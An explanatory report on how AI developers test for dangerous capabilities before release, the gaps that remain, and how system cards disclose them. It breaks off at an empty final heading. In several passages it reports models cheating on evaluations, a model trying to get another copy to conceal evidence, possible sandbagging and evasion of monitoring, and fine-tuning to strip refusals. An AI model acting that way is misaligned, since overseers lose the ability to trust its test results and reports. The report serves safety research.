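# Releasing AI systems whose dangerous capabilities cannot yet be fully measured

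## What is tested before release, and what can remain unknown

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The results are not always conclusive. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs code for its users. According to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*, the company decided to treat the launch as "High capability" in biology and chemistry and activated the safeguards that go with that level. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several precautionary releases in 2025, in which developers could not rule out that a new model would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons and released it with extra safeguards. People disagree about whether the law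 should make developers answer the open question first or let them release the model if they state what they do not know.

### Tests, thresholds and safeguards

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. Most developers test for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks, and for the ability to act autonomously or to speed up AI research. The cheapest tests are sets of questions with known answers, for instance on why a virology experiment went wrong. For cyberattacks, testers can give the model a computer and a target inside a closed environment and count how often it breaks in. In red-teaming, people or automated systems attack the model as an adversary would and adapt to what they find. An uplift study is slower and more direct. Some people attempt a task with the model's help, others attempt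 it without, and the difference in their results is the uplift. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) classes uplift studies as a kind of field test.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or a law requires stronger protection. Developers write thresholds into their safety frameworks as if-then commitments. For example, a company might commit to tightening its security, restricting deployment and monitoring use in real time if a model can meaningfully help novices create and use a biological weapon. The consequences of reaching a threshold vary between companies. In the version of OpenAI's framework that Bengio, Clare and colleagues summarise, a "High" model could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and needs safeguards. A "Critical" model could open unprecedented pathways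 to such harm, and development halts until the safeguards meet a higher standard. Version 1.1 of Meta's framework forbids the release of a "High" model. The frameworks typically don't set an explicit numerical limit on acceptable risk, whereas aviation and nuclear power do.

An if-then commitment works only when someone knows whether its condition is met. A measurement gap is a question about a model's dangerous capabilities that matters to the release decision but that tests have not answered. When the unanswered question is whether the model has crossed a threshold, the commitment alone does not settle what the developer must do.

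Safeguards are measures meant to stop people from misusing a capability, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and limits on who has access. They leave the capability itself in place, and people can get around them. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues cite a competition whose participants found over 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 AI systems in commercial use. Even with good safeguards, it still matters what a system can do, because that affects how good the safeguards have to be.

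Developers report all this in a system card, the document that sets out a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a model aimed at life-science research, covers biological and chemical tests (laboratory protocols, virology troubleshooting, a screen on how coronaviruses enter cells), cybersecurity, AI self-improvement, and safeguards, including "trust-based access".

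### Which releases a developer can take back

In a full release through the developer's own servers, anyone who signs up can use the model, but the model stays on those servers. The developer can still add a filter, close an account or withdraw the model, but it cannot undo what users have already learned from the model or done with it.

A limited release works the same way with fewer users. In November 2026 OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber, a model that finds and exploits security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that the company planned to widen access over the following weeks to every customer it had approved for advanced security work. The smaller group limits the damage if the tests missed something and gives the developer time to find out.

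Publishing the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, is different because anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but as Bengio, Clare and colleagues explain, nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise describes open-weight models as coming with "no undo button". Anyone with a copy can also train the model further to remove its refusals.

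Gaps in measurement matter more when a release cannot be reversed. If a hosted model turns out a year later to have a capability that the tests missed, the developer can still restrict or withdraw it. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot recall the model, and anyone with a copy can apply later improvements in prompting, tools and training to it. This concern extends to capable models, since Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. A hosted release is reversible only while the developer keeps the weights secure, because theft would have much the same effect as publication. Bengio, Clare and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

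### Why success and failure are unequal evidence

A model that fails at a dangerous task is often said to have passed its safety test, so the words "pass" and "fail" are confusing here. Below, "success" means that the model performed the task.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. A model that passes a test can do at least what the test required, but one that fails might have passed with better elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance through prompting, tools, time or further training. The paper's main example involves an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, though the reasoning applies to newer ones. On a cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited a common type of memory flaw in 5% of cases. Other researchers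 then gave it better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and structures its attempts, and it exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on elicitation. Suppose that before the test evaluators put the probability that the model has the capability at *p*, and that the test brings out a capability that is really there with probability *s*. Suppose also that a model without the capability always fails. After a failure, the probability that the model has the capability anyway is

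$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)}.$$

If *p* is 30% and strong elicitation makes *s* 90%, a failure lowers the probability to about 4%. If weak elicitation makes *s* 30%, a failure lowers it only to about 23%. These inputs are invented for illustration. In practice, nobody knows *s*. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out the best a model can do. For the same reason, *Frontier Lag* (2026) treats a capability claim that does not describe the elicitation used as a claim about a testing configuration only.

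The order of testing can make this worse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework under which the developer runs in-depth tests, with fine-tuning and tools, only if preliminary tests cannot rule out a hazardous capability. This saves effort on clearly harmless models, but if the preliminary tests miss a hazardous capability, the developer never runs the in-depth tests that might have revealed it.

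This asymmetry has two limits. First, success proves only that the model can do the task tested. Models sometimes use shortcuts to answer multiple-choice questions correctly, and a high score on questions about laboratory protocols does not show that a model could help someone produce a weapon. Second, failure can be significant evidence when the concern is human misuse, because evaluators then need to find only what an attacker could find, not everything the model could ever do. They may also have advantages that an attacker lacks, such as a version of the model without refusals or the means to fine-tune it. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can likely outperform amateurs, but perhaps not states. Evaluators lose most of this advantage if the weights are public.

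### Three classes of measurement gap

Measurement gaps differ in what it would take to close them.

Developers can close some gaps in what they know about a model with reasonable effort before release. For example, to find out whether a model would exploit more software flaws with better tools and repeated attempts, engineers can build those tools and rerun the test with more attempts.

A costly gap is one that existing methods can close, but only at very high expense or after a long delay. The standard example is how much a model improves a novice's chances of completing the laboratory work behind a biological weapon. Testing the model on a set of questions does not settle this. An uplift study in which novices do laboratory work, with harmless stand-ins for the dangerous steps, would come much closer, but it needs participants, laboratory space and months to run.

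More money and time would not close some gaps in testing, because nobody yet has a method for getting the answer. For example, testers may have no way to tell whether a model that recognises a test is deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. Fine-tuning may reveal a hidden skill when humans can supply training examples of it, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that no such examples exist for a skill beyond what humans know. The problem is current. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra had. More generally, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues hold that no established method can give high-confidence assurance about a model's worst case.

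Gaps in testing can move between these classes. A new technique can make it possible, though expensive, to test for something that previously had no test, and which tests count as reasonable depends on who pays and how long a delay is tolerable. The developer usually knows the most about the cost, so outsiders may find it hard to check a claim that a test was too expensive.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sorts the field's problems differently, by whether they stem from a lack of scientific consensus, conflict with established risk-management standards, or poor implementation of what everyone already agrees on. The two schemes partly overlap. A gap without a method usually reflects missing science, and a gap that stays open even though closing it is affordable often reflects poor implementation. The paper's scheme has no separate category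 for questions that scientists know how to answer but that are very expensive to answer. The choice between waiting and releasing is hardest to avoid for these questions.

Evaluation of all three classes is also limited to the dangers that evaluators have thought of. If nobody has considered a capability, a developer can neither test for it nor report that it is untested.

### The competing rules

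Under a closure requirement, the developer must close a measurement gap before it releases the model. If an affordable test exists, the developer must run it; if the test is expensive, it must pay or wait; and if no method exists, it cannot release the model until someone invents one. The rule must also set a standard of proof. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues write that current tests are in general not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, so if a legislature demanded certainty, many gaps that affordable tests could otherwise close would have no method for closing them.

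Under a disclosure requirement, the developer may release the model before closing the gap, provided it discloses the gap. This permission is the same for all three classes, but how much the developer must disclose varies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 lists among its limitations that models "might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe". A rule could accept a statement like that, or it could also require the developer to explain what would follow if the belief were wrong. Similarly, US environmental review has long required agencies to obtain missing information when they can afford it and otherwise to assess what its absence means.

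Developers already hold models back without any such law. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before each move from research to internal use to outside release, and names GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company has held back. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, drawing on reporting by Axios, reports that some researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI favour restricted access for the most advanced systems, while others question whether to train stronger ones at all for now.

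A law could combine several approaches that lie between the two rules. Precautionary classification means treating a model as if it had crossed a threshold because tests cannot show that it has not. The developer can then choose safeguards without first establishing whether the model has crossed it. The same uncertainty remains at the next threshold, since a model treated as High might be Critical. OpenAI rated the biological capabilities of GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion model High, and thezvi doubts that they deserve the Critical label but is "not so confident that they don't".

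Limiting access to an AI system leaves some of its dangerous capabilities unmeasured, but reduces the number of people who could exploit them. A law could base the number of people allowed access on the available evidence, and let it grow as results come in.

A developer can release a model before testing is complete, on the condition that the remaining tests are done by a deadline. Outsiders can do some of this testing. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio regularly runs a set of 542 biology prompts on released models to see which requests they refuse. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), which covers October and early November 2026, most models barely changed, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the benign prompts to about 57%. These prompts test safeguards, and later tests of capability would need deeper access. The condition matters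 only if the developer can act on a bad result, which is possible when the model runs on its own servers but not once the weights are public.

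## Experiments on how much the tests miss

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how much AI models help beginners with laboratory work. The researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience access to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use AI models and the internet, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

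Both groups worked on the same five tasks, which together model reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers stated the goal of each task but gave no instructions, so participants had to find the methods and choose the materials themselves. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

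The interval matters more than the fact that the ratio is below 1. If 66 of every 1,000 novices would succeed with the internet alone, the data are compatible with anywhere from about 16 successes with AI help (a ratio of 0.24) to about 173 (a ratio of 2.62).

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. When they planned the trial, the researchers had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

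After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI help multiplies a novice's success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. For the three central tasks together, the estimate is slightly lower, at 1.32. Partial progress also suggests a benefit, since a larger share of the AI group got through at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. AI help is therefore most likely modest, but the trial doesn't rule out zero help or a doubling of success. Hong and colleagues note that the field has not agreed on how much uplift counts as meaningful, so it is also unsettled whether a doubling would be alarming.

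The trial could overstate or understate the real risk. A real project would be harder, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one continuous process. But a more skilled user might have got more help from the models. Participants had four hours of training in using them, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could read images. The models also date from mid-2025. For these reasons, Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as an estimate of the worst case.

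The trial gives some idea of how much work it would take to close this gap. It used eight weeks of laboratory time and 153 paid participants, but its interval still runs from a decrease to more than a doubling, and the paper appeared almost six months after the last session. By the standard formula, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with the 90% power the team had aimed for would take roughly 350 people in each group, more than four times as many in total as took part.

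### What a run of failures proves

Cyberattacks are easier to test repeatedly. The UK government's AI Security Institute uses a simulated network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. One model completed all 32 in 3 of 10 runs, and a newer checkpoint (a version saved later in development) did so in 6 of 10.

The three successes showed that the model could carry out the attack, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it would succeed. The exact 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 runs, and about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. If both versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance more than a third of the time. A developer can narrow these intervals with reasonable effort by running the test more times, but more runs would not show how well the model would do against a live network whose owners are defending it.

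Failure needs more arithmetic. Suppose that a model succeeds with probability *q* on each run and that the runs are independent. The probability of *n* failures in a row is then $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which this probability drops to 5%:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05, \qquad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 20 failed runs, $0.05^{1/20}$ is about 0.86, so the bound is about 14%. A model with a success rate of 14% or more would fail 20 times in a row at most 5% of the time. With 10 failures the bound is 26%, and getting it below 1% takes 299 failures.

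With a bound of 14%, the test has ruled out frequent success, but an attacker who can keep trying after failures needs to succeed only once. By the same equation, a model that succeeds 14% of the time has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

The bound also assumes that the runs are independent and that the success rate is the same in the test as in real use, and either assumption can be false.

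Runs are not independent when the same obstacle stops all of them. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that an agent capable of a task may still fail because it meets a CAPTCHA, reaches a service's usage limit, or gets stuck on a badly built interface. If one obstacle blocks all 20 runs, the evaluator learns about as much as from a single failed run, for which the upper bound on the agent's success rate is 95%.

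A model's success rate changes when people outside the laboratory use it differently. They may have better tools or spend more on each attempt, and they can choose the easiest target. They can also step in when the model gets stuck, which automated tests seldom allow. Better scaffolding raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate from 5% to 71%. That increase was far larger than any statistical bound on the earlier test would have allowed, because such bounds cover chance variation between runs but not changes in the setup.

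More runs and better elicitation also compete for the same budget. Kapoor and colleagues cite an experiment in which Anthropic's agents built a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, for about $20,000. At that price, twenty runs would cost $400,000, and the 299 needed for a 1% bound would cost about $6 million. Kapoor and colleagues therefore favour a few long, realistic attempts in which people may help the agent past incidental obstacles. In their first experiment, an agent developed a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store for about $1,000, with one avoidable human intervention. An experiment like this can reveal a capability early, but if the agent had failed, the single attempt would have shown very little.

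### When the model outgrows the test

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives them software tasks and rates each task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. It then estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds in half of its attempts. This measure is relevant to thresholds for autonomy and AI research, because a model that can work alone for weeks could do much of the work to build its successor.

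In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard setup. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the attempts that involved cheating.

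| How METR scored the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. No scoring rule is obviously right, because it is unclear whether an agent that cheats can do the task without cheating, and excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust.

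METR nevertheless concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts the model below the lower High threshold in that area. METR's conclusion is plausible, but an argument from the trend is least reliable for a model that breaks with the trend, which is the kind of model a threshold test is meant to catch. METR also discloses that OpenAI had to approve its post, but says it changed no conclusions as a result. It asks readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

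Cheating aside, METR was running out of hard tasks. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that, to estimate a model's ability, METR needs some tasks the model can solve and some it cannot. Once a model solves some of the hardest tasks, few are left to set an upper limit on the estimate.

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This lowered the top of the confidence interval for the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. The interval was wide again for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its time horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, describes the benchmark as nearly saturated.

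METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest. One attempt at each of the other 26 would take at least 208 hours of skilled work, at eight hours or more per task. A large developer could easily pay for this, and could fix the shortage of day-long tasks with reasonable effort. Adding tasks that last for weeks would be costly, because one person's attempt at a 270-hour task takes almost seven working weeks, and before that someone has to design the task and write a scoring system that a model cannot exploit.

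Changes to the test setup had smaller effects. When METR moved the same tasks to different testing software, two of the five models it compared, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly worse. The central estimate for o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes. This difference in elicitation is real but small compared with the uncertainty from having too few hard tasks.

METR has since extended the suite again, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In one of the new tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Despite the larger suite, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe capabilities relevant to AI R&D as "getting harder to measure" in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities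 are improving rapidly*, METR's post on its November results.

A test suite can overstate how useful a model is at work, even when the model has solved nearly all of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the October figure was 35%. METR's strictest scoring had already put GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours in June. The tasks and methods differ, so the figures do not contradict each other, but Kapoor and colleagues give a reason to expect models to do better on benchmarks than at work. A task precise enough to serve as a benchmark is also precise enough for a developer to train for, and real work is often less precise.

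One way around the limits of test suites is to study how fast a developer is improving its models. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. In August 2026 the company said that it did not believe its models had reached that point, and it let METR examine the claim from inside for 11 weeks. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the company's use of its own AI. The unusual access improved the estimate, but the range extends well above and below a doubling, so it did not settle whether the company had crossed its threshold. Outsiders cannot easily check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the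 reasoning behind it.

Evaluators also have limited capacity. METR warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may measure some models well after release and skip others entirely. Those models' capabilities can go unmeasured, for a time or permanently, even where a method for measuring them exists.

### Training a model to do its worst

Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can retrain it, so a test of the released version can miss what the model could later do. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to estimate the worst case by retraining the model themselves, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment.

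They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, who could do a lot of extra training but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they first trained the larger version of gpt-oss to stop refusing. It then refused nearly no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. They trained it further to perform better in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity.

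The retrained model did substantially better on many biology tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On OpenAI's own tests, it scored one point higher than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its High threshold, on one test and lower on the others. On tests that SecureBio ran, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than a leading open-weight model, DeepSeek R1-0528, with web browsing.

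In cybersecurity, the extra training hardly helped. Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error. In five simulated networks, every model tested scored 0% without hints. Most of the failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon, and training on security puzzles did little to fix these. The other elicitation methods the researchers tested added at most four percentage points.

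Wallace and colleagues estimate from the pattern of scores that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level set. A well-funded attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but someone trying to stay unnoticed inside a live system probably could not. The same success rate per attempt can therefore pose very different levels of danger, depending on the consequences of failure for the attacker.

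The result is stronger evidence than a test of the released model, because the researchers had OpenAI's best training methods and removed the refusals first. Wallace and colleagues still give several reasons why it may understate the model's maximum capability. Their training datasets were fairly small and did not cover every relevant skill. Their agents worked with basic tools, while other researchers have improved results with systems that divide a task among several agents. OpenAI had also filtered some hazardous biological material out of the original training data, and further training on such material might have given the model knowledge it lacked in the experiment.

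The comparison with other open-weight models probably errs in the opposite direction, overstating how much gpt-oss adds to what was already available. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the competing models, so they probably understate what an attacker could do with them. This supports their conclusion that the marginal risk of the release was small, a finding that contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. But the total risk could still be large. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could bring open-weight models to High or Critical levels.

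Finding out how dangerous gpt-oss becomes in the hands of the attacker OpenAI described is expensive, but OpenAI paid for enough training and testing to answer much of that question. Researchers have no method for determining the most dangerous the model could become in anyone's hands, because they cannot show that nobody will ever get a better result than theirs.

### Models that recognise a test

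All these methods assume that a model tries as hard in a test as it would in real use. Evaluators have reason to doubt this, because METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment.

A model can recognise a test without underperforming on it. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating raised its score, whereas sandbagging would lower it, so the cheating is not evidence that the model was hiding an ability. It does show that a model can respond to features of the test rather than to the task the test is meant to represent. If a model can also tell tests from real use, it could behave differently in the two settings, and a low score would be hard to interpret.

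Repeating the test does not solve this problem. In the earlier example with strong elicitation, the test had a 10% chance of missing a capability, so the model's failure lowered the probability that it has the capability from 30% to about 4%. If that 10% is the chance that a capable model would deliberately fail every run, further failures leave the probability at about 4%.

The upper bound would be lower after 2,000 failures than after 20, but it would describe only how often the model succeeds when tested. To get below 4%, evaluators would need separate evidence about whether the model was holding back.

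A lack of observed misbehaviour is hard to interpret, because the model may be behaving well or hiding its misbehaviour. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol had misbehaved during internal use, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported this behaviour, because it suggested that the company would also notice worse behaviour. METR also said it might worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

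No method exists for closing this gap with an ordinary test before release. METR considers it impossible to tell from such a test alone whether training is merely making models better at evading a developer's monitoring, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. With that access, outside evaluators could at least examine how a model behaved during training and in everyday use inside the company, where there are fewer signs of a test.

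## Reviews of what developers publish about their tests

Under a disclosure requirement, regulators, customers and the public see mainly what the developer writes. They can judge a release only if those documents show which questions the tests left unanswered. Several groups of researchers have checked whether they do, some by examining system cards and others by examining developers' safety frameworks.

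### A checklist for biology and chemistry tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for reporting tests of a model's ability to help with chemical and biological weapons, drawn up in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, but not uplift studies or red-teaming. Its 28 criteria concern the threat a test relates to, how testers built and graded it, how they elicited the model's performance, what the model scored, how people score on the same test, and how the developer drew conclusions from the scores.

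In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to the spring 2025 system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two authors separately rated each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. All three authors then settled the disagreements and invited the companies to comment. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, and the total in the comparison is 23.

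Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partially met for some test in at least one card, and eight of those were fully met. The accounts of individual tests met fewer criteria. OpenAI's account of a test on laboratory protocols met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, but its account of a set of long-form questions on biological risk met only 8 of 22. The account of Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23, and that of Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

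These cards were among the most detailed of their time, so the typical card was probably worse. All three researchers also helped write STREAM, and they accept that others might rate some items differently. Apparently nobody has published STREAM scores for newer models. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed, so their figures may be too low for cards from late 2026.

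### The items most often missing

None of the three cards met the remaining seven criteria, which include a full description of elicitation, an example question, and a statement of what results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

A model's failure on a dangerous-capability test is much weaker evidence that it lacks the capability if testers made little effort to elicit it. Readers cannot judge that effort when a developer reports the failure without describing the elicitation.

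Without an example question, readers may not know what a test measures. Anthropic reported results on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, but Reed and colleagues could not tell whether the questions required the model to recall facts or to reason and plan. If they required only recall, the model's ability to plan might not have been measured, and readers could not tell this from the description.

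A developer should also explain what evidence would have led it to a higher risk rating. Otherwise readers can't tell whether any plausible result would have raised the rating. Anthropic published a threshold for each test but did not explain how results on several tests would combine into a decision.

Disclosing a detail may not help readers who don't know why it matters. OpenAI stated in o3's system card that it ran a virology troubleshooting test as multiple choice with one right answer per question. o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. SecureBio, which had developed the test, later ran a harder version in which the model had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier format may have hidden the improvement, though SecureBio published its recommended format only after the o3 card came out.

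Scores also need a point of comparison. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to the comparison, the model scored higher than the experts on three tests, and the difference was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of one test.

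Developers sometimes have good reasons to leave things out. Elicitation details can help attackers or competitors, and published questions can end up in the training data of later models, which spoils the test. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposes three tiers of reporting to balance openness against such risks. Under STREAM, a developer can withhold sensitive details and still get credit if an independent organisation sees them and publishes a statement about them. Readers then depend on that organisation's judgement, but they know that someone outside the company has seen the details.

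A more basic limitation of using STREAM as a disclosure requirement is that a model card can meet all 28 of its criteria without listing the questions that the developer's tests left unanswered. Readers would then have to work out the measurement gaps for themselves.

### Results with and without safeguards

When a model gives no useful answer to a dangerous question, it may lack the knowledge or it may be refusing, so readers need to know whether the safeguards were on. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reviews what six companies published about their 2024 models. It describes each company's reporting but does not score it.

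Only OpenAI, in its card for o1, gave detailed results both with and without safeguards. Google reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude models without stating how often that version refused, and gave no results with safeguards on. Meta wrote that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" from Llama 3.1 but did not clearly state which version it tested. Alibaba published a cursory evaluation of how often its model complied with harmful requests, and DeepSeek published no safety evaluation in its card for DeepSeek-V3.

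Together, the two kinds of result can support different release decisions. If a model has dangerous capabilities but its safeguards reliably block them, the developer may be able to release it safely on its own servers, but publishing the weights would be unsafe. If a model has no dangerous capabilities but often fails to refuse harmful requests, it may be safe to release now, though the developer needs better safeguards before releasing a more capable model. If a model has dangerous capabilities and weak refusals, the developer should not release it in any form until it improves the safeguards.

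Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with an experiment on four models. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the questions on a multiple-choice chemistry test correctly. The researchers then had the questions rewritten as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a filter classified as unsafe. GPT-4o complied with about half of these, and o1 with 10–15%. The two models would have looked about equally risky from their chemistry scores alone. The experiment is too small to establish how safe either model was, and the researchers present it only as an illustration.

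Readers have reason to want results from tests of both a model's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards. A model may have a capability that testing did not reveal, and a safeguard that holds in testing may fail against a new attack. One objection is that a developer needs to show only that the model cannot do harm or that it always refuses harmful requests. This would be a good reason to report only one set of results if tests could establish either claim.

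### Which dangers the published tests cover

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, compared how eight companies test for dangerous capabilities. For one leading model from each, it recorded what the company had published about the scope and methods of its tests, and wrote "Not Mentioned" where it found nothing. It did not grade the tests in this comparison.

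| Area | Companies that mentioned tests | Companies that mentioned none |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud |
| Cybersecurity | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud |
| Autonomous AI research | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud |
| Scheming and misalignment | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI | Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud |

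The first column covers disclosures that vary widely in detail. Meta mentioned expert-designed tests for biology and chemistry but did not disclose their scope or methods. Anthropic described many biological tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 but, according to the comparison, ran none for chemical risk.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers nine companies and evidence up to June 3, 2026. Seven outside experts graded the companies' practices, and elicitation was one of their six indicators for risk assessment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. The other four, including Mistral, failed. xAI still had no data on autonomous AI research. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, so the grades are less precise than the record of what each company had mentioned.

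### What developers commit to in advance

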